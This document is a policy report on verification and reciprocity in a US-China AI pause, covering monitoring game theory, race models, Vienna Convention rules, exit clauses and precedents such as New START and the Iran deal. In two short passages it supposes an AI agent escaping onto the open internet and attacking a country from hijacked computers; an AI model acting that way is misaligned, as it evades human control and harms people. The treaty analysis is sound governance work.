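Suppose a country expects its rival to comply and is deciding whether to cheat. Let $m$ be the rate at which monitoring would expose a breakout, in findings per month, and let $w$ be the response window in months. The chance that no finding arrives in time is $e^{-mw}$, in which case the cheat gets $T$. If a finding does arrive, the rival restarts its programme and the cheat gets $R$. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

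$$C \ge e^{-mw}T + (1-e^{-mw})R.$$

Subtracting $R$ from both sides gives $e^{-mw}(T-R) \le C-R$. Taking logarithms then gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

The logarithm measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is $\ln(2.2/1.5) \approx 0.383$. With a response window of 12 months, $m$ must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout.

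That is surprisingly weak monitoring. It would catch only 32% of breakouts in time, but this is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 if caught. A cautious government might still refuse to rely on a system that would miss two-thirds of breakouts. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require a rate of $\ln(10)/12 \approx 0.19$, six times as much monitoring.

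Deterrence also requires the rival to restart development after a finding of cheating. It would do so here, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. If a race were dangerous enough to make waiting worth more, the threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout.

### How much monitoring each country will pay for

Each country pays $\eta m$ for monitoring, where $\eta$ is the cost per unit. It joins only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid this cost, so $C - \eta m \ge R$. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore

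$$m \le \frac{C-R}{\eta}.$$

Gan sets $\eta$ at 27, which gives a limit of $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month. Deterrence needs only 0.032 at the start of the pause, so an agreement is possible. The stricter system that limits a breakout's chance of success to 10% would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

The two conditions together give the shortest response window with which an agreement can hold, the critical window:

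$$w^* = \frac{\eta}{C-R}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} = \frac{27}{1.5} \times 0.383 \approx 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

When the countries differ, each must prefer complying to cheating, and the one that gains less from cooperation limits how much they will pay.

### Why an agreement can expire while both sides comply

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. As the gap closes it has less to learn and must rely on its own, slower research. If both of these worked at constant rates, the catch-up time would be

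$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right),$$

where $G$ is the capability gap, $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research.

The follower's research speeds up, though, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. A later breakout therefore takes less time to succeed, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between them looks the same.

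| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

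The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the agreement can't start. The date falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months or if computing power doubles every three months.

Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the agreement. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a compliant pause by about a third, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the date to month 25.5. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer than it would without this duty if the extra checks add less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

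### How the gap between the countries matters

The follower can resemble the leader in computing power, in capability or in what it expects to get from a race, and each similarity has a different effect. In the table, the cost of monitoring is fixed at 27 and restarting is assumed to involve no delay.

| Case | Response window at the start (months) | Critical window (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
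|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| Equal capability and computing power; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Leader expects 45% of control in a race | 12.0 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| Leader expects 55% | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
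| Leader expects 60% | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

#### Computing power and capability

A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. Halving the cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months, which would let an agreement start. Gan's formula for a follower that relies only on its own research implies that the agreement would last about five months.

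At the full cost, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would have to be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start. The minimum falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's computing power, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. The present gap looks more favourable. If China is seven months behind and has a tenth of American computing power, the same formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months. Plan A would make this harder over time, because it lets China's computing power grow to more than half of America's.

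The leader can also lengthen the window by protecting its research. Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while slowing the follower's research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security at the leader's labs might therefore help an agreement as much as tighter chip controls, and the follower would have less reason to object.

When countries are equally capable, a breakout has no gap to close, so the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months' worth of progress were decisive, no agreement could start at the baseline cost. If it took 18 months' worth, the agreement could hold until month 22.8.

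#### Expected shares of control

The effect of unequal shares comes from the follower's payoffs. If the leader expects 55% of control in a race, the follower expects 45%. The follower's C falls from 2.5 to 2.32 and its R from 1.0 to 0.88, but its T stays at 3.2 because a successful breakout still gives it full control. It therefore gains less from cooperation, 1.44 instead of 1.50, and finds cheating more tempting. As a result, it will pay for less monitoring, even though deterring it takes more.

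At 45% for the leader, the positions are reversed and the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.7. A leader with poor prospects is more tempted to cheat, and this result holds only because Gan fixes the time the follower has to answer a leader's breakout at 12 months. If this window also starts at 12 months and shrinks as computing power grows, Gan finds that an agreement with equal shares lasts until month 12.4. Applying the same formulas to the 45% case gives month 6.8, while the 55% case stays at 10.8, so the agreement with equal shares lasts longest of the three.

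### Paying the follower to comply

Drafters can't easily change what a country expects from a race, but they can offset it with money. The calculations below were made for this report with Gan's formulas and do not appear in the paper. If the leader expects 55% of control, it gains 1.56 from cooperation and the follower gains 1.44. A small transfer of 0.06 from the leader to the follower, equal to 6% of the value of survival in the game, makes both gains 1.50.

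One way to make the transfer is for the leader to pay 0.06 of the follower's monitoring bill. Both countries will then pay for up to $1.50/27 \approx 0.0556$ findings a month instead of 0.0533. The follower is as tempted to cheat as before, because it gets this help whether it complies or not. The critical window becomes

$$\frac{\ln(2.32/1.44)}{0.0556} \approx 8.58 \text{ months}.$$

Alternatively, the leader can pay the follower the same 0.06 only if both comply. This has the same effect on what they will pay for monitoring, but it also raises the follower's payoff from complying without raising its payoff from cheating:

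$$\frac{\ln(2.32/1.50)}{0.0556} \approx 7.85 \text{ months}.$$

| Arrangement | Critical window (months) | Last month, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 8.94 | 11 |
| Leader pays 0.06 of the follower's monitoring cost | 8.58 | 12 |
| Leader pays 0.06 unless monitoring exposes a breakout in time | 8.31 | 13 |
| Leader pays 0.06 only if both comply | 7.85 | 15 |

The conditional payment adds about four months to the agreement, compared with one for the subsidy. As the third row shows, roughly half of the extra benefit disappears if the leader pays whenever inspectors have found nothing, because a country that cheats undetected also collects the money. The leader should hold the money back until it is clear that no breakout took place, perhaps in an account that neither country controls alone.

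A larger conditional payment of 0.2 brings the critical window back to 6.89 months, which cancels the effect of the unequal shares. But it makes the leader the reluctant party, since the leader then gains only 1.36 from cooperation. If the time the follower has to respond to a leader's breakout shrinks with computing power, the agreement would last only until about month 8, which is worse than with no payment. The smaller payment of 0.06 doesn't have this problem.

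### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. It is also the latest date these inputs allow, because the game leaves out discounting and any catastrophe before the end, and including either would require more monitoring. Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra under Gan's direction. A reader can reproduce the two conditions on monitoring by hand, but the catch-up times come from a simulation.

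The levels of risk matter as much as the cost of monitoring. A race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe in the game but 80% in the scenario behind the simulation, where a full 36-month pause carries only 2.3%. With the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once. An agreement of this kind seems to require that governments fear a race enough to cooperate, but not so much that they would let a cheater win.

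The gain from pausing also depends on what happens when one country finishes first. With a 24-month mutual pause, the risk of catastrophe falls to 7% if the first country's finishing ends the danger from the other's programme, but is 79% if the other country continues its programme.

A second assumption is that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the 36-month pause does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to reach the final milestone, AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating would help this follower only if it could use its temporary lead for something valuable, such as a successful cyberattack on the leader.

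The game also covers only one review block, the decisions the two governments make at a single review date. The governments can't punish a breach in later rounds or renegotiate. Findings are always true and public, so neither government restarts because of a false alarm. Repeated dealings would probably make cooperation easier, and false alarms would make it harder.

The formulas treat each country as a single decision-maker that weighs average outcomes, without elections, rival ministries or labs with their own interests. People under competitive pressure may not behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant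 difference to their choices. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to choose it more often, but that result was weaker and came from an exploratory analysis. Governments have advisers and intelligence agencies that the participants lacked, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that a follower will respond to a small change in expected payoffs as smoothly as the formulas imply.

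#### Racing remains an equilibrium

Even when both conditions on monitoring hold, the two countries may race. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 when monitoring exposes the cheating in time and 0.6 when it doesn't, which averages about 0.73 at the start of the pause. A country that races because it suspects its rival can therefore give the rival reason to race too. A drafter can use the two conditions to judge when an agreement could work, but not whether the countries will trust it enough to start.

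Two papers that model competing firms reach similar results, and both suggest that their models may also apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses its speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When disaster is unlikely, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. At high risk, the restrained strategy is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. The longer firms can hide new capabilities, the harder restraint is to sustain. The restrained strategy is unequal because the leader waits while the follower catches up, whereas Gan's pause keeps the gap between them fixed.

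*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds uncertainty about whether a rival is rational or will never stop racing. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Starting the pause at the same time in both countries, and inspecting both from the first day, would leave less room for such waiting.

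### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that two identical countries tend to race when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of going faster. Because the countries are identical, the model can't show which would object to a pause first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which has a lead. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states equally. A state that pauses may still get there first, and if it does, its system is safe.

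The question is how costly loss of control must be before a state prefers to pause. Let $K$ be that cost, in multiples of the benefit of winning safely, and let $p$ be the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. If the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low ($\sigma = 0.1$ in the model), the thresholds are roughly

$$K \ge 5.2p - 1 \quad\text{if the rival pauses}, \qquad K \ge 19.7p - 1 \quad\text{if the rival races}.$$

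A state whose rival is likely to win has less to lose by gambling, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The table gives the minimum $K$ for leaders of different strength, calculated with the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if the follower does | Follower pauses if the leader does | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
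|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 88% | At any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

The table has examples of the four possible situations. With a 73% leader and a cost of 2, the follower races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. At a cost of 3.5, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. At a cost of 5, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by pausing too. With an 88% leader and a cost of 2, the leader pauses and the follower takes advantage by racing.

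Judging by Roussel and colleagues' thresholds, a race can be harder to avoid when one state has a moderate lead than when the two are level. They nonetheless describe an unavoidable race as most typical of nearly level states. With these settings, racing is the only stable outcome at any cost below 1.6 when the states are level, and at any cost below 2.8 when the leader has a 73% chance of winning. The range narrows again when the leader's chance is 88%.

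They also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't measure $K$, which represents how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning.

The two models seem to have different implications for whether a large lead helps. In Gan's model, a bigger lead gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. The moratorium model has no inspectors and no response window, so a bigger lead only makes the follower less willing to pause. Both effects could be real. Gan acknowledges that they would oppose each other if a wider lead also raised the leader's expected share of control, but neither model includes a comparison of their strength.

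In both models, a follower with poor prospects in a race is harder to satisfy than the leader, and a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe win, the cost at which the follower would join an 88% leader in pausing would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. In Gan's example, reducing the value of control from 4 to 3 shortens the critical window to 4.6 months and lets the agreement last until about month 30. A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with whichever country came second would therefore help in both models, as long as each country believed the other would keep it after winning.

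## Making one state's duty depend on another's conduct

A country would have to keep a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI only after it had won the race, when the loser might have no way to enforce the promise. Until then, each country can hold the other to an agreement more directly, by keeping its own promises only while the other does the same. Morrow (2009) argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that international law works only to the extent that the parties can enforce it on themselves.

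*Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane, *International Organization*, 1986) likewise starts from the absence of any central enforcer. Its summary distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equal value between particular partners, as when two governments trade one inspection for another. Diffuse reciprocity has a looser standard of equal value, and the partner may be a whole group of states. A government relies on diffuse reciprocity when it reports its AI accidents for years without counting what it gets back, and expects other governments to treat it well in return.

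Specific reciprocity is easier to judge, but drafters can easily tie it to the wrong conduct. Suppose American labs have twelve serious accidents a year and Chinese labs have three. If each government owed one report for every report it received, the US government could stop after its third. Each government's duty should depend on whether the other reports all its serious accidents, which is much harder to observe.

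Diffuse reciprocity works only if a state will need goodwill later. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against the survival of its rivals. A state that expected overwhelming power might not care about its reputation, because others would have few chances to punish it. Its intentions might also change once it had that power. Patell and Guest think that promises are more credible when rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible, which is roughly the situation today. But a drafter shouldn't rely on general good standing to protect the duties that matter most near the end of a race.

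### Whom a duty serves

Whether a state can sensibly withhold its own performance also depends on whom the duty serves. Pauwelyn (2003), in *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations*, separates duties that are bilateral in nature from collective ones, and points out that both can occur in a treaty with many parties. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who drafted reports on treaty law for the International Law Commission in the 1950s, had used three classes:

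- **Pairwise duties** run between two states at a time. Diplomatic immunity is the usual example, since one state can restrict another's diplomats without affecting anybody else's.
- **Interdependent duties** make sense only if all the parties perform them. Fitzmaurice's example was disarmament.
- **Duties owed regardless** don't depend on what anyone else does. A state may not commit genocide because another state has done so.

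The boundaries between the classes are debatable, and Urs (2024), in *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations'*, treats the interdependent class as hard to define. An AI agreement should therefore state which class each duty belongs to. The table classifies three likely duties.

| AI duty | Class | What a breach does to the others | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Interdependent | May give the violator a lead over every other party | Let the others suspend the limit, in stages and after a short inquiry |
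| Notification of an incident that affects one other state | Pairwise | Leaves that state without a warning | Withhold routine information, but keep sending urgent alerts |
| Safety testing before release | Owed regardless | Raises the risk of an accident that may cross borders | Keep testing and respond in some other way |

Notification is an imperfect fit for a duty that depends on another state's conduct. If an AI agent has escaped onto the open internet, any state may need the warning, so the duty to report the escape should be owed to all the parties.

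### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules on when a state may respond to another's breach by not performing its own obligations. These rules apply only to binding treaties, so they don't cover the US-China incident channel.

The text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980) requires a "material breach", which means either rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A report submitted a day late would probably not qualify, but a secret training run at ten times the limit almost certainly would.

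| Situation | Who may respond | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty between two states | The other party | Suspend or end all or part of it |
| Treaty among many states | All the other parties, if unanimous | Suspend or end it, for the violator alone or for everyone |
| The breach hits one party especially hard | That party | Suspend all or part of it between itself and the violator |
| The breach radically changes every party's position | Any other party | Suspend all or part of its own performance towards everyone |
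| The provision protects people under a humanitarian treaty | Nobody, under this article | Nothing |

Suppose five states accept a training limit and one breaks it badly. If the duty were pairwise, a specially affected state could suspend the limit only towards the violator. That would be meaningless, because a lab that trains a model above the limit exceeds it towards every state at once. The rule on radical change covers such cases by letting any of the other four states suspend the limit altogether, including towards the three that complied.

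Safety testing has the opposite problem. The exception for humanitarian treaties covers provisions that protect people, and a testing rule in an arms-control or trade agreement probably would not count. The drafters would have to write that no party may suspend testing because of another's breach. Article 60 allows this because the treaty's own provisions take precedence over it.

If a state owes only due diligence over its labs, a lab's secret run may give the other parties no material breach to invoke.

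#### The timetable

The Convention's procedure is far too slow for AI. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects, they have twelve months to settle the dispute. Either can then ask for conciliation, which allows up to four months to appoint a commission and another twelve for its report. If each step took its full time, the procedure would last 31 months, and the report wouldn't be binding. In Gan's model, discussed in the previous section, the response window starts at twelve months and then shrinks.

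The United States has never ratified the Convention, and China joined with a reservation against the conciliation procedure, so these two governments couldn't rely on even this timetable. An AI treaty needs its own deadlines, set in days or weeks.

### When answering in kind hurts the state that answers

A state that answers a breach by committing the same breach may lose more than it inflicts. Suppose that testing a model costs a state 1 and avoids an expected loss of 2 at home and 0.8 in a rival country. If the rival stops testing and the first state does the same, the first state saves 1 but expects to lose 2, a net loss of 1, while its retaliation imposes an expected loss of only 0.8 on the rival. The rival therefore has no reason to believe a threat to stop testing in response.

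Withholding an incident alert can be a more effective threat, because the state that needs the warning bears most of the loss. But an escaped AI agent could use the computers it has taken over abroad to attack the country that withheld the alert. Withholding it may also look like complicity. Urgent alerts should therefore continue even when two governments have stopped sharing everything else.

Suspending a training limit is the most credible of the three responses. In Gan's example, a state does better by restarting training than by waiting while its rival advances. It may still regret the result, because both states return to a race they had agreed was too dangerous, and they can't fully undo what they do next. The Vienna Convention requires parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. A lab that trains a much more capable model during a suspension arguably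 obstructs resumption, because even if it deletes the model, its researchers will remember how they built it.

False alarms can permanently end compliance when each state copies the other's last move. Suppose each of two governments complies this month if it believes the other complied last month, and otherwise suspends the limit for a month. One false alarm makes them take turns suspending. A second false alarm during this exchange makes both suspend at once, and neither complies again because each sees the other suspending. If each side wrongly accuses the other in 2% of the months in which the other complied, the first false alarm comes after about two years on average, and permanent collapse about four years later. A rule that lets a state return to compliance after a short inquiry, whatever the other did last month, would break the cycle.

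### Choosing when the duties start

An entry-into-force threshold keeps a treaty from binding any state until enough states have joined. This protects the first states to ratify from being bound alone, but the threshold also determines which states can block the treaty.

If a treaty names states that must join before it takes effect, each of them has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states in its second annex, as *Nuclear Powers' Disarmament Obligation* (2013) explains. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because eight of the 44, including the United States and China, have not ratified it and Russia has revoked its ratification. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so a treaty can have some influence before it takes effect.

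If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, no single state can block it, but it may take effect without the states that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications and took effect in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed it.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including richer and former communist countries that accounted for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once the United States refused to join, the protocol could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

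A similar test based on computing power could be met without China even at a threshold of 90%, since other countries hold 92% of the total under the shares that Plan A assumes. The safest rule for a training limit is probably to require that both the United States and China join, along with countries holding a set share of the remaining computing power. This gives the two states a veto, but either could defeat the limit by staying out even without one.

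### Moving in stages

Complying in stages reduces what each state risks by going first. Suppose two countries each have to open twelve large data centres to inspectors. If one opens all twelve and the other then backs out, the first has exposed its whole programme and got nothing in return. If both open one site each month, a country whose partner backs out will have opened at most one more site than its partner.

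Twelve monthly steps would take longer than the seven-month lead Finke thinks the United States has, so it would make sense to start the limit on training at once and stage only the inspections and the exchange of sensitive information.

### Suspending part of an agreement

A suspension clause should specify which duties a state may suspend, who decides whether a breach has occurred, and how the duties resume. One workable version for a training limit would give the accused state 14 days to explain, give an inspection body another 30 to report, and then allow the other states to raise the limit one step for 90 days. The old limit would return automatically unless the parties renewed the suspension. These periods are illustrative, but the automatic return matters because otherwise one party has to concede first.

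Hardware might eventually let states respond to a breach without breaching the agreement themselves. Finke mentions proposals in which each party holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure. The parties could then stop a violator's development by withholding their keys, while keeping to the limit themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having each bloc build the tamper-proof casing around the other's chips, so that each has a reason to make it hard to defeat. They would not let one bloc build the processor that enforces the rules on the other's chips, because the builder could include a deliberate flaw that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The technology is still a proposal, and Finke assumes an early agreement would have to do without it.

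### Leaving the agreement

Finke's July 2026 survey covers the exit clauses of arms-control and environmental treaties. None of those treaties defines when it has achieved its purpose and should end. The clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave while the problem remains.

| Treaty | How long it lasts | Notice for leaving | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
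| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody |
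| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X requires three. North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Drafters can prevent this by stating that a state that revokes its notice must start the full period again.

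A state that lawfully leaves one treaty can lose other agreements as a result. Most of the nuclear treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the state judges this for itself. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, and left lawfully six months later. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty that would have cut both countries' warheads.

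If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice. A state might instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and states that had discussed this danger during negotiations could hardly claim that they hadn't. An exit clause that explicitly covers this situation would be safer.

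#### Why four months

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit on training. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the agreement before the outsider is ready. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but the fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four, so Finke chose four months. That is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara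 Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010. Close monitoring of the outsider's chips could justify a longer period, and faster construction would require a shorter one.

A member that leaves the agreement may be more dangerous than the outsider in the scenario. If it started building a data centre on the day it gave notice, and matched the fastest construction on record, the centre could be ready on the day the state became free to use it. Inspections and a ban on building new capacity for a forbidden run should therefore continue through the notice period.

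Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsiders, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a weak precedent, since it had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it. Without such a clause, a government might refuse to join, or might cheat when it would otherwise have left openly.

### Evidence from the laws of war

Treaties on the conduct of war test conditional promises most severely, because the parties are fighting each other. In *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Peeler (2016) notes that states often provide for responses in kind when they negotiate agreements, and that this practice was historically central to the law of armed conflict.

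*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) tested whether reciprocity explains which states obey those laws. Morrow rated how well each side in the wars between states from 1900 to 1991 complied toward each of its enemies on subjects such as prisoners, poison gas and bombing, using a four-level scale from full compliance to none. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to the conduct of other states. Compliance was worst where individual soldiers had most scope to break the rules on their own.

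These are correlations, and democracies may ratify the treaties they already mean to keep. The result on joint ratification is the most useful for AI because it supports a common binding text over the separate statements that the United States and China have issued. China's ratification alone would be weak evidence of how it would behave. The finding on soldiers suggests that reciprocity between governments will work less well for duties that many private labs can break without their government's knowledge.

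Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. In Gan's model, however, the temptation to break an AI pause grows as computing power increases. The two therefore imply different times for a country to inspect most heavily. Gan's model seems the better guide to a long pause, but heavy early inspections would also catch a state that had never meant to comply.

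### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Their inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The two countries extended the treaty in 2021 for the five years it allowed, but inspections never resumed. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to allow them. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and his government accused the United States of non-compliance.

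The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the American government called Putin's suspension legally invalid. In response, it stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces in March and most notifications about the movement of missiles and launchers in June. Russia did not resume inspections or data exchanges.

Russia had said it would keep to the limit on warheads, and both countries appear to have stayed at or near it. The US State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia may have exceeded the limit slightly for part of 2024, but saw no large increase. The duties to share information collapsed, while the main limit mostly held. Each side had its own reasons not to build more, so one can't credit the treaty with all of this restraint.

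In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin's offer was a simple conditional commitment, but by then neither country had inspectors who could check whether the other was observing the limits.

### The Iran nuclear deal

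In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The exchange took place in stages, and the main sanctions relief came in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

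The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran had no comparable sanctions to impose in return. It waited a year and then abandoned the limits step by step, citing a clause that let a party stop performing some or all of its commitments if others failed to meet theirs.

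| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment |
| September 2019 | Dropped limits on research into faster centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | Dropped its limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections |
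| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% |

The slow pace left room for a settlement. Iran said it would reverse the steps if it got its sanctions relief, but it never got enough. European governments opposed the American exit but could not make their companies risk American penalties. Iran's response therefore also affected states that had wanted to keep the deal. Some of it was irreversible, because engineers who had learned to run better centrifuges would keep that knowledge even if Iran dismantled the machines. AI researchers would gain knowledge in the same way while a state's duties were suspended.

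The deal also had a "snapback" clause to restore UN sanctions. Normally any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the snapback, if a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had already left the deal.

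Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause that allowed it was due to expire. By that June, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China called the move invalid.

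The procedure for snapping back UN sanctions on Iran worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China couldn't block it. It was much less effective as a deterrent, and Iran exceeded the deal's limits for six years despite the threat. Using it also meant restoring all the sanctions at once and giving up what remained of the deal, so the Europeans held back for years. An AI agreement could copy the rule that a veto can't stop penalties from returning, but apply it to smaller penalties that governments would be willing to use. It should also bar a state that has left the agreement from invoking them.

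### Experiments on conditional promises

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a promise's form, which historical cases can't. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) had people with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a shared fund. Some negotiated a single commitment for everyone, some negotiated individual commitments, and some negotiated a common package tailored to each person's situation. The single commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, and enforcement increased cooperation most under that commitment. A likely reason is that a person who agrees to a higher common figure raises everyone else's contribution too.

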